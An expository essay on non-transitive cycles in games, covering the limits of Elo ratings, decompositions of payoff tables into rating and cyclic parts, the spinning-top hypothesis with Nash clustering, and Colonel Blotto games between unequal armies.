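# Non-transitive strategy cycles and whether game strength lies on a single scale

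## What a single scale of strength assumes, and how a cycle breaks it

A non-transitive cycle is a set of players or strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, so none of the three is strongest. Similar cycles occur among human players and among computer programs. They matter because the usual measures of competitive strength assume that cycles do not exist or are too small to worry about. Chess federations, online gaming sites and public leaderboards for AI models all publish one number per competitor and rank competitors by it.

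### Ratings, policies and payoff tables

The best-known number of this kind is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. If the first player's rating exceeds the second's by D points, then

chance that the first player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's chance to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%, which is odds of ten to one. The prediction depends only on the gap, so a player rated 1,500 has the same chance against one rated 1,300 as a player rated 2,700 has against one rated 2,500. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser. In the standard update, as described in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), a player's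 rating changes by the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning, multiplied by a constant such as 16 or 32. With a constant of 32, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

A rating can belong to a person, whose play changes over the years, or to a policy, which is a rule for choosing moves in every possible situation. "Always play rock" is a policy, and so is a trained chess program whose parameters no longer change. A payoff matrix is a table showing how each policy does against every other. In a game without draws, the two win rates for any pair of policies add up to 100%, because one side's wins are the other side's losses.

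Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, define transitivity on such a table. Whenever A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, A must also beat C more than half the time. If this holds throughout and no pair is exactly level, the players form a total order, meaning that one of any two players is stronger and "stronger than" never runs in a circle. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, point out that a true order exists only if the game itself is transitive. Sorting a list of ratings produces what looks like a total order even if the game is not transitive.

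### Three programs in a circle

Suppose three programs play each other many times, with these results (each row gives that program's winning percentage against the program at the head of the column):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70 | 30 |
| B | 30 | – | 70 |
| C | 70 | 30 | – |

If program A wins 70% of its games against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 70% against A, Elo ratings cannot represent the cycle. When all three start with the same rating, the formula predicts 50% for each pairing. If every pair meets equally often, A's rating rises from its games against B and falls by the same amount from its games against C, and the changes cancel for B and C too. Balduzzi and colleagues proved the general rule that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Here every program wins half its games, so the ratings stay equal and the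 formula remains wrong by 20 percentage points on all three pairings. More games do not reduce this error, because it does not come from a shortage of data.

Uneven pairings make the problem worse. A result of 70% corresponds to a gap of about 147 points. Suppose the organiser schedules A against B and B against C but never A against C. The ratings then settle with A 147 points above B and B 147 above C. The resulting 294-point gap implies that A would beat C 84% of the time, but A actually wins 30%. If the organiser had left out a different pairing, a different program would have come top. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that the ratings have exactly one resting point for fixed winning chances and a fixed schedule. They also proved that some change of schedule moves this point unless the winning chances fit the Elo model perfectly,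 so a rating in such a game depends partly on who played whom.

Real programs have formed such cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed published results for several versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and for an older program called Zen. One AlphaGo version, which relied on a network for judging positions, beat another, which relied on a network for proposing moves, in 70% of games. The move-proposing version beat Zen every time, but Zen beat the position-judging version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to the wider set of eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Most games are probably partly transitive and partly cyclic. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes real-world games as tending to be hybrids of this kind. StarCraft II is a standard example, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for that game, against all its predecessors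 partly to avoid cycling through the same strategies.

### What "strength is one number" can mean

The statement that strength lies on a single scale usually combines three claims. The first is that the relation "A beats B" has no cycles. The second, which is more ambitious, is that one number per player predicts the winning chance for every pair, in which case strength is additive. The third is that strength in one game carries over to others. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against another, so treating them as a single claim causes a good deal of confusion.

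Additivity is a much stronger assumption than the absence of cycles. In the Elo model, rating gaps add, so odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Many games without cycles violate this rule. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games in which the top player beats both others narrowly, while the middle player beats the bottom one easily. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. Over a full round of games, A averages 55% and B averages 70%. When every pair meets equally often, Elo ranks players by their average, so it puts B first even though A is favoured against both opponents and the game has no cycle.

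Tang, Wang and Jin tested the one-number model on eight sets of real results: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, renju, StarCraft, Hearthstone decks, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. For most of these, they fitted ratings to half the games and checked whether adding those ratings improved the model's account of the other half, which should not happen if the one-number model is true. The model failed on all eight sets. However, the chess set alone holds more than eleven million games, and a test on that many games can detect very small departures from the model. Players' skill also changes over time, which breaks the model even without a cycle. The result did not establish cycles directly, because in most of the sets the great majority of pairs never met. On six of the eight sets, Elo or a close relative predicted the next game better than richer systems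 that can represent cycles. Tang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, since a flexible model with few games per player to learn from predicts worse than a simple model that is slightly wrong.

Whether strength carries over between games is a separate question. A program could top a chess ranking that contains no cycles and be unable to play Go at all. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Competitor C finishes ahead of A in most events and ahead of B in most events, yet Elo gives C and A the same rating. When voting rules are applied to the five results, some make C the winner and others produce a tie between C and A. Combining events can even create a cycle where no single event has one. If three events finish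 in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B in two of the three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this problem in elections in the eighteenth century.

Averaging can always produce a single number, whatever the agents are like. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as, roughly, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they average over all computable tasks, giving simple ones more weight. The meaning of such a number depends on the weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that Legg and Hutter's fall too heavily on the simplest tasks. A crude method may still work well enough in practice. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared ways of ranking agents across many tasks and found Elo consistently reliable at reducing ranking errors, despite its known theoretical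 failures, though a newer method did better on results from Atari games.

### Doing well on average and having no bad opponent

So far no player has adjusted to its opponent. In game theory, a best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best response gains against it than perfect play would concede.

Best responses and exploitability are easy to compute in rock-paper-scissors. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, gathered 43 small programs, most of them from competitions held around 2000, and had them play matches of a thousand rounds, with a point for a win and minus one for a loss. One program plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. The best response is to play rock every round, which wins 60% of rounds and loses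 20%, gaining an average of 0.4 points a round, or 400 a match. Perfect play would concede nothing on average, so the program's exploitability is 400. In the experiment, the opponent that did best against it took 399.8 points from it.

The solution is a mixed strategy, a random choice among policies with set probabilities. Against a player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal chance, every policy breaks even on average. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. Exploitability is zero exactly when the strategies are in equilibrium.

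The guarantee covers the average over many games, not each individual game. Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess (a variant in which players see only part of the board), aims at equilibrium play and therefore randomises. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) gives an opening in which Obscuro, with small probability, loses in two moves. Any beginner who knows these moves can sometimes beat it. The designers accepted this because they wanted equilibrium play rather than the best way to exploit a particular weak opponent.

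A fourth program, D, could pick A, B or C from the circle at random before each game and play as that program would. It would score 50% against each of the three and have the same Elo rating as they do, although each of them loses 70% of its games against one of the others. Ratings of this kind therefore don't show how well a program does against its hardest opponent.

The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs show that a high average score doesn't guarantee a small worst loss, or the reverse. RANDBOT, which plays at random, averaged 0.2 points a match and lost only 1.2 to its worst opponent. RUSSROCKER4, which tries to predict the other side's next move, averaged 172 points but lost 530 to its worst opponent. Its average also depends on the field, which included some deliberately poor entries. GREENBERG, winner of the second competition, did well on both measures, averaging 288 points and losing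 fewer than 4 to its worst opponent. However, that worst loss covers only the opponents in the pool. Learning programs trained against each of the 43 separately raised the average worst loss from 316 points to 420.

A newer case comes from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game built for AI competitions. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, pitted the reigning champion, ByteRL, which plays without looking ahead, against a program that searches through possible turns. In one configuration the searching program won 50.5% of their games, which makes the two about equal on any rating scale. Rubin then trained an exploiter against each, meaning an agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent. The exploiter trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, while the one trained against a version of the searching program won 61.9%. The 28-point gap is approximate, because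 the searching program knew its opponent's deck when it played the exploiter but not when it played ByteRL. Still, the gap seems too large for that difference alone to explain.

Measuring strength by the worst case can also mislead. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent can find is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Nobody would call the two programs equally good. They differ in how hard the winning line is to find, so Timbers and colleagues propose looking at how much training an exploiter needs. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) makes a related distinction between superhuman play, which beats people and strong practical rivals, and perfect play, which picks an optimal move in every legal position. An exploiter can take advantage of the mistakes of a program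 that is superhuman but not perfect, and exploiters have done this even to very strong Go programs.

Arguments about advanced AI often infer that a more capable system would win any contest with a less capable one, which assumes that strength lies on a single scale. If strength has cycles, a system could have the best average results and still lose regularly to a particular opponent, perhaps a weak one. How far the inference holds depends on how common such opponents are near the top of the ranking, and on whether they keep winning once the stronger side can adapt.

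## Mathematical results on how much of a game is cyclic

Most competitive games fall somewhere between a strict ranking and rock-paper-scissors, so it is more useful to ask how cyclic a game is than whether it contains a cycle. A theorem shows that any payoff matrix can be split exactly into a part that ratings explain and a part that they cannot. There is also a conjecture that cycles are most common among middling players and rarer near the top. The evidence for it comes mainly from experiments with small games, which leave a good deal unresolved.

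### Splitting a table into ratings and a remainder

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. An even match has log-odds of 0, while log-odds of 1 mean a 73% chance of winning and log-odds of 2 mean 88%. The underdog's log-odds are the favorite's with a minus sign. One unit equals about 174 Elo points. If strength is additive, log-odds add up along a chain of players. For example, if A has log-odds of 2 over B, and B has 2 over C, then A should have 4 over C, or a 98% chance of winning.

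Each player's rating is the average of their log-odds against the whole field, counting 0 for a match against oneself. If A's actual figure over C is only 1, A's rating is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, B's is (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0, and C's is (−1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1. The difference between two players' ratings is the part of their result that the ratings explain, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The table below also covers a case where A's figure over C is −1, so C is the favourite. The ratings are then 1/3, 0 and −1/3.

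| Case | Pairing | Log-odds | Explained by ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A usually beats C | A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | A over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C usually beats A | A over B | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| | B over C | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| | A over C | −1 | 2/3 | −5/3 |

A remainder of −1 for A over C is the same as +1 for C over A. The remainders therefore form a cycle in which A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A, all by the same amount. If A still usually beats C, the cycle distorts the margins, but the higher-rated player is still favored in every match. But if C usually beats A, the results contradict the ranking, because A is rated highest and C lowest. In that case, the ratings give A a 66% chance of beating C, but A wins only 27% of the time.

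Rating differences add up to zero around any loop of players. The remainder measures how far the actual log-odds are from doing the same. For three players, it equals the sum of the log-odds around the loop divided by three, which gives (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1 in the mild case and (2 + 2 + 1)/3 = 5/3 in the severe one. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of winning chances exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every three players. They call the rating part "transitive", although it meets the stricter condition of being additive.

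The underlying mathematics is combinatorial Hodge theory, which applies the ideas of slope and circulation from vector calculus to networks. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) applied it to ranking in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. They recommended publishing the size of the remainder with any ranking to show how far to trust it. They also noted that a large remainder may come from real cycles in what people are comparing rather than from noise or error. A ranking can also be reliable between broad groups even if it is worthless within them. In their example, diners may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still agree almost unanimously that the delicacies are better than the fast food.

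The two parts are geometrically at right angles, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. When A usually beats C, the squared log-odds total 9, and the cyclic part accounts for 3 of that, or a third. When C usually beats A, the cyclic share is 93%. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) shows that three players cannot form a cycle if the cyclic share is a third or less. The case where A usually beats C is exactly at this threshold.

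For larger groups, most possible tables are largely cyclic. Ratings for m players contain m − 1 free numbers, because only the differences matter. Hamilton and colleagues note that the cyclic part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. For 100 players, that makes 99 free numbers for the ratings and 4,851 for the cyclic part. If results were random, the cyclic part would therefore be much larger than the ratings part. Cebra and Strang try to explain why hierarchy, a special case mathematically, is nearly the rule in real competitions.

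Any percentage from this method depends on which players are in the table. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the split to aligning language models, proves that it is unique, but only for a fixed population, with a player's rating defined as the average payoff against that population. Adding an exact copy of C to the severe case above changes the ratings to 0 for A, 1/2 for B and −1/4 for each C. B moves from second place to first, although no one plays differently.

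A game can also have a cyclic part without containing a cycle. Suppose players are ranked so that the higher-ranked player always wins, and each win scores 1 and each loss −1. This game has no cycles, but ratings cannot reproduce its scores, because a gap of fifty places earns the same score as a gap of one. As the number of players grows, the "cyclic" share of the sum of squared scores approaches a third. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* makes the same criticism of a related method, which breaks a table of scores into several simpler games, and gives an example of a fully transitive game whose components are all cyclic. Who beats whom depends only on the sign of each score, and these methods do not necessarily preserve the signs.

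### The disc game

With three players the remainder is a single number going round a single loop. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extended the split to infinite populations, such as every possible setting of a neural network, and described a simple game in which ratings explain nothing. In their disc game each player is a point in a disc, with coordinates measured from the centre. The payoff to player v against player w is

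v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Under this formula, v beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every opponent less than half a turn clockwise. Three points spaced evenly around the rim form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Moving them inwards narrows the winning margins without changing who wins. Every player's average result over the whole disc is exactly zero, so all the ratings are equal.

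Self-play, in which a program trains against itself, fails here. The best response to a point on the rim is the rim point a quarter-turn clockwise from it. If a program repeatedly learns the best response to its latest version, each new version beats the one before it. After three rounds, however, the program loses to its original version, and after four it is back at that version. Self-play relies on the assumption that a program that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, and in a game with a large cyclic part that assumption can fail at every step.

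The same formula can improve a rating system. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* gave each player an ordinary rating plus a position in a disc, and refitted the results of the eight Go programs. The new system predicted the right favourite in all three pairings of the cycle formed by two AlphaGo versions and Zen, while Elo got two wrong. Its predicted chances were within about five percentage points of the actual results. A system with three numbers per player should fit better than one with a single number, so the improvement shows that the cycle has a simple shape more than it tests prediction.

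Bertrand and colleagues dropped the separate rating. Any table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, and they proved that each disc game is either wholly transitive or wholly cyclic, setting aside borderline cases. It is transitive if all the players lie to one side of the disc's centre and cyclic if they surround it. At most one disc game in the sum can be transitive, and in that one each player's two coordinates amount to a strength and a consistency. A more consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably and loses more reliably to stronger ones. These two numbers can describe a player who is a narrow favourite against everybody, the kind of player that Elo ranks too low.

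### Cycles of astronomical length

None of this limits how long a cycle can be in games people play, and Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles can be enormous. Their proof treats moves as messages. A player who chooses among eight moves can send three bits of information, since the opponent sees the move. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits while a win and a loss are both still possible.

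In such a game, the theorem runs, take any table of wins, draws and losses with up to 2ⁿ rows and columns, rounding down. Some set of policies in the game produces exactly that table. The construction is almost embarrassingly direct:

1. Give every policy a number and a copy of the table.
2. Have each policy spend the opening spelling out its own number through its moves, while reading the opponent's number from the moves on the other side.
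3. Have both look up the result prescribed for that pair, and play the rest of the game so as to bring it about. The policy that is due to lose throws the game.

Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2^5.58 is slightly less than 48, tic-tac-toe contains every possible pattern of results among 47 players, including a cycle through all 47. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues divide the 19-by-19 board into two halves of 180 points, leaving out the central point. Each player fills one half and encodes a message in the order of their moves. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits. The board always looks the same after 360 moves, and Black then either resigns or plays on the central point, depending on the prescribed result. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. In video games such as StarCraft, where a player can make a small movement in the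 opponent's view sixty times a second, players can communicate at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

These figures are lower bounds. Rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative because the first move ends the game, yet it has a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues built a toy game with 161 policies and counted more than 140 cycles in it, although the theorem guarantees patterns among four players.

The theorem is very weak evidence about serious play, however. A Go player who places 180 stones according to a code, then resigns when a lookup table requires it, would lose to any competent opponent who wasn't part of the arrangement. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that the policies in these cycles are very weak and that people are unlikely to play them. The theorem also covers every pattern of wins and losses, so the same argument can be used to show that tic-tac-toe has both a cycle of 47 strategies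 and a set of 47 strategies in strict order of strength. One reviewer of *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* remarked, in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), that almost any game with a sequence of moves would satisfy the theorem, even one with random results at the end. The theorem therefore can't explain what is special about the games people enjoy.

### Nash clustering and the spinning top

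How well a single scale describes strength depends on where the cycles occur. Czarnecki and colleagues suggested that a game is worth practising only if players feel they are improving and there are several styles of play that counter one another. They expected styles to matter less as players get better, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. Few policies sit at the very bottom either, because losing to everybody is also hard. Their spinning-top hypothesis is that if strength is drawn as height and the amount of cycling as width, the game is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

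They introduced Nash clustering to measure the width. The method first finds the mixture of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly, which is unique. The policies with nonzero probability in that mixture form the top cluster. The method then removes those policies, finds the equilibrium of the remaining matrix to get the next cluster down, and repeats this until no policies are left. A cluster's position in this order measures the strength of its policies, and the number of policies in it measures how much cycling there is at that level.

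This method gives cleaner answers on the three-player tables above than the split into ratings and remainder. When A beats both B and C, the equilibrium is A, and each player forms a separate cluster. When C beats A, all three players are in the same cluster. If a game has no cycles or draws, every cluster contains one player, however uneven the margins.

Even in a game shaped exactly like a spinning top, a policy in the top cluster can lose to one in a lower cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a higher cluster at least breaks even against a lower one when both play their best mixtures, but this result does not extend to individual policies. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, while a fourth player, D, always beats A but always loses to B and C. The equilibrium mixes A, B and C equally, and D loses to that mixture on average. D therefore falls into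 the second cluster, even though it beats A every time.

### The test on nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games. Eight were small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which the player who makes a line loses, Connect Four, 3-by-3 Hex, and Go and Quoridor (a game of walls and pawns), each on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used 900 agents from DeepMind's training of AlphaStar.

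For each board game they generated 2,000 agents. Most of these looked ahead a fixed number of moves, from none to nine, and played at random where the search did not reach the end of the game. They made 50 copies of each setting with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's "random" choices. About 900 of the agents used their search to try to lose, to fill in the bottom of the spinning top. Another 150 estimated the value of a move from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games. Each pair played twice, once from each side. Many agents had identical results against every opponent, and removing these duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game.

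All nine games had the predicted shape, with small clusters at both ends and large ones in the middle. Several games that theorists designed for study did not, including the disc game, a simplified poker, and Blotto. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing towards the top.

A further experiment used the same tables to imitate training. It began with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a new agent that beat the current population on average. To make the test hard, the new agent was always the weakest one that qualified. Small populations kept cycling. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, training reached the strongest agents in almost every case. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in an artificial game built from Elo ratings. This fits a theorem in the same paper that a new policy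 that beats every member of a complete cluster must belong to a higher cluster. Nobody can compute the required size in advance for a large game, because that would mean searching the whole game tree, which would already solve the game.

The experiment on population size is the more convincing half of the work. The outline may have a simpler explanation. The NeurIPS reviewer suggested that a random table might produce the same bell shape, and an appendix to the paper partly supports this. The table looks like a spinning top if each player's payoff is a difference in strength plus random noise for each pairing, and strengths follow a bell curve. Most players then have middling strength, so there are enough near-equals in the middle for the noise to create cycles. The outline may therefore be wide there because of how many agents the sampling put there.

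The way the agents were built also affects the narrow end. An agent's seed changes its play only where its search runs out. In tic-tac-toe, which lasts at most nine moves, an agent that looks nine moves ahead searches the whole game, so all 50 copies play identically and 49 are removed as duplicates. Much of the variety among strong agents is therefore lost before the cycles are counted. Picking the most even equilibrium has the opposite effect, since it tends to make the top clusters larger. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that search depth is a good stand-in for skill, because strong human players do not necessarily look further ahead than novices.

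A more serious gap is that nobody trained an agent to beat the best ones. Training from different random seeds varies the agents only at random, and exploiting a particular flaw may take a long and improbable sequence of moves that none of them will find. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues warn that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that the sample only partly covers. Somebody who had seen rock and paper but never scissors would conclude that paper is simply better. The StarCraft agents included some that DeepMind had trained as exploiters, but they all came from one training process, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that their result describes AlphaStar's population and not necessarily StarCraft II. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same outline in games between people.

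Cebra and Strang offer a rival explanation, in which strong players might form a hierarchy because they play alike, whether or not the game is narrow at the top. They assume that small changes in how an agent plays usually cause small changes in its results. Among very similar agents, one agent's advantage over another is then nearly a linear function of their differences, and linear advantages are additive. As the agents become more alike, the cyclic part shrinks faster than the rating part. In one simulation with random games, the population began with no hierarchy, and selection made the agents more alike until only about 6% of the structure was cyclic. If the best players of a game have all learned from each other, or from the same training method, their results may look transitive because the players are similar. An outsider with a different style could still upset the order.

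The mechanism has an exception when a population settles around an equilibrium inside the range of possible behaviour. No small change then gives an advantage, so the straight-line part vanishes and cycles can survive. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium lies at the edge of the range, the cyclic share fell to zero. In the game of chicken, which has an interior equilibrium, it settled at about 10%, or about 40% when offspring differed ten times as much from their parents. This is evidence against the expectation that cycles must fade as play improves in games where the best play is a balanced mixture.

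### What perfect play guarantees

Whatever the structure among weaker strategies, a two-player zero-sum game has a strategy at the top that no opponent can exploit. For chess, the result is named after Ernst Zermelo, who published an article on the subject in 1913. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, state that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. They extend the result to every finite game in which two players take turns with complete information. The usual argument works backwards from the final positions, whose results are known. A player one move from the end can pick the best available result, which fixes the value of that position. Repeating this step fixes the value of every earlier position, back to the opening move.

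When players move simultaneously or hide information, a fixed policy may not secure the value of the game, but John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a mixed strategy that does so on average. If the players take each side equally often, that value is an even score. A perfect player therefore cannot belong to a cycle, because every member of a cycle loses to another member.

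An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a tie on average against any opponent, but it may not exploit a weak one. In the disc game, the player at the exact centre draws with everyone, so it cannot beat even the weakest opponent on the rim. Uniformly random play in rock-paper-scissors only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every round. Chess may be similar. If the starting position is a draw, a perfect policy may choose any move that preserves the draw, including one that lets a beginner escape defeat. In a tournament full of beginners, a flawed but aggressive player could finish well ahead of it. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues therefore aimed to train varied populations rather than a single best agent, because exploiting a new opponent takes a repertoire of different policies.

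Nobody has a perfect policy for chess or full-board Go. In September 2026, Dornbusch (2026) reported Elon Musk's prediction that chess will be "entirely solved", under the headline *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*. Even superhuman Go programs don't play perfectly, since exploiters have beaten them.

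## Colonel Blotto games: how often the side with fewer resources wins

Each plan in an unexploitable mixed strategy may still have a counter. Colonel Blotto games show how much this matters when one side is plainly stronger. Two sides divide fixed armies among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and whoever sends the larger force to a field wins it. In the classic version each side tries to win as many fields as it can, while in the majority version it only needs to win more fields than its opponent.

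### Nine troops on three fields

Suppose each side has nine troops to place on three fields. The plan (4,4,1) beats the even split (3,3,3) because it wins the first two fields. The plan (5,2,2) beats (4,4,1) on the first and third fields. The even split beats (5,2,2) on the second and third, so the three plans form a cycle.

A smaller army can beat each of these plans too, if its commander knows which one is coming. With eight troops, (4,4,0) beats (3,3,3). With seven, (5,0,2) beats (4,4,1), and with six, (0,3,3) beats (5,2,2). In each case the commander gives up a field with the largest garrison and sends one troop more than the enemy has to each of the other two. If the largest garrison is L, the other two hold 9 − L troops between them, so the attack takes 11 − L. L is at least 3, so an informed commander with eight troops can beat every nine-troop plan. If troops are finely divisible,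 just over two-thirds of the enemy's force is enough to win a majority of three fields, and just over 51/101 of it is enough to win a majority of 101.

The larger army can defend itself by randomising. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) extends a method in which a side with nine troops places 5, 3 and 1 on three fields in random order. One enemy troop on a field then ties with the garrison of 1 a third of the time. Two troops beat that garrison, three also tie with the garrison of 3, and so on. If a tie counts as half a field, each extra troop adds exactly one-sixth of a field, up to six troops on any one field. An enemy with eight troops can therefore win an average of 8/6 of the three fields, or 44%, but no more.

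The same random order can be tried against every possible plan in the majority version, counting a level result as half a win:

| Smaller army | Expected share of fields | Best chance of a majority | Chance if it knows the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 troops | 44% | 33% | 100% |
| 7 troops | 39% | 25% | 100% |
| 6 troops | 33% | 17% | 100% |

Six troops placed as (0,4,2) always beat nine placed as (5,3,1), but if the smaller army doesn't know the order of the 5, 3 and 1, it wins at most one contest in six. Dziubiński proves that the smaller army can guarantee itself the shares in the second column, so these are the results when both sides play perfectly. The majority figures are upper limits, because a mixed strategy designed for the majority version might let the larger army reduce them further.

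### From Borel to Roberson

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921, and he and Jean Ville solved the case of equal armies on three fields in 1938. The colonel's name comes from a research memorandum that Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner wrote for the US Air Force in 1950. They solved the game for equal armies on any number of fields and for unequal armies on two fields. Gross and Wagner's treatment of unequal armies remained the state of the art for more than fifty years, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026).

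Games with three or more fields are harder to solve because a good strategy must make the number of troops on each field unpredictable while keeping the total fixed. Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, found the equilibrium payoffs for every pair of budgets, treating troops as divisible. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, solved the whole-number game for equal armies using the General Lotto game, an easier game in which a side may sometimes exceed its budget as long as it keeps to it on average. Some whole-number games between unequal armies are still not covered by a general solution. Dziubiński lists seven troops against five on three fields among them, although a computer can solve any game that small.

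### What a budget buys

Let n ≥ 3 be the number of equally valuable fields, and let r be the weaker side's budget divided by the stronger side's. Roberson's result gives the weaker side's expected share of the fields for four ranges of r. The last column shows the case of eight fields and a stronger side with 200 tokens.

| Budget ratio r | Weaker side's expected share | Against 200 tokens on 8 fields |
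|---|---|---|
| Above 2/n, up to 1 | r/2 | 120 tokens: 30% |
| 1/(n − 1) to 2/n | 2/n − 2/(n²r) | 40 tokens: 9.4% |
| Between 1/n and 1/(n − 1) | rises in steps | 25 to 28.6 tokens |
| 1/n or less | 0 | 25 tokens or fewer: 0 |

*Errata* (Roberson, 2010) moved the point r = 2/n, where both formulas give the same share, from the first of these ranges to the second. At the lowest values of r, the stronger side can put as many troops on every field as the weaker side has in total. Because ties go to the stronger side, it then wins every field, even if the weaker side knows its allocation.

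With 200 tokens on eight fields, the stronger side averages 25 per field, and in equilibrium its number on each field is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. Each token that the weaker side adds to a field, up to 50, therefore raises its chance of winning there by one-fiftieth. Its 120 tokens win 120/50 = 2.4 of the eight fields on average, or 30%, however it spreads them. In its own equilibrium strategy, the weaker side leaves each field empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks a number between 0 and 50 at random. The stronger side therefore has a 40% chance of winning a field before it places any tokens there, and each token adds 1.2 percentage points. Over eight fields, its 200 tokens give it an average of 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6 wins, the remaining 70%. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) describes the weaker side's random abandonment of fields as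 guerrilla warfare.

So the plans form cycles, although the budgets are strictly ordered. Every plan has a counter unless one side is overwhelmingly stronger, and in experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues the cycles among Blotto plans grew larger towards the top of the strength range. Yet when both sides mix their plans well, the side with more tokens wins more fields on average, and beyond the stepped range every extra token raises that average. These advantages still don't add up in the way Elo ratings require. With armies of 400, 200 and 100 tokens on nine or more fields, the first wins an average of 75% of fields against the second, and the second wins 75% against the third. Elo ratings would therefore imply that the first wins 90% against the third, but the true figure is 87.5%.

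When a third player is involved, a player can gain by giving resources to another. Paarporn and Marden describe two players who fight a common enemy on separate sets of fields. In some cases, one can publicly transfer part of its budget to the other and both benefit, because the enemy shifts troops towards the recipient. A player never gains by simply discarding resources in this model.

### Winning most of the fields

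A side that expects to win 30% of the fields might win a majority fairly often and few fields the rest of the time, or it might almost never win a majority. With equal armies on three fields, neither side can take all three if both use their whole budget, and Kovenock and Roberson show that any solution to the game of maximizing the expected number of fields won also solves the majority version. They say the majority version is otherwise largely an open question. *Two Notes on the Blotto Game* (Weinstein, 2012) has some results for unequal budgets, but Paarporn and Marden still report exact equilibrium strategies for three fields only.

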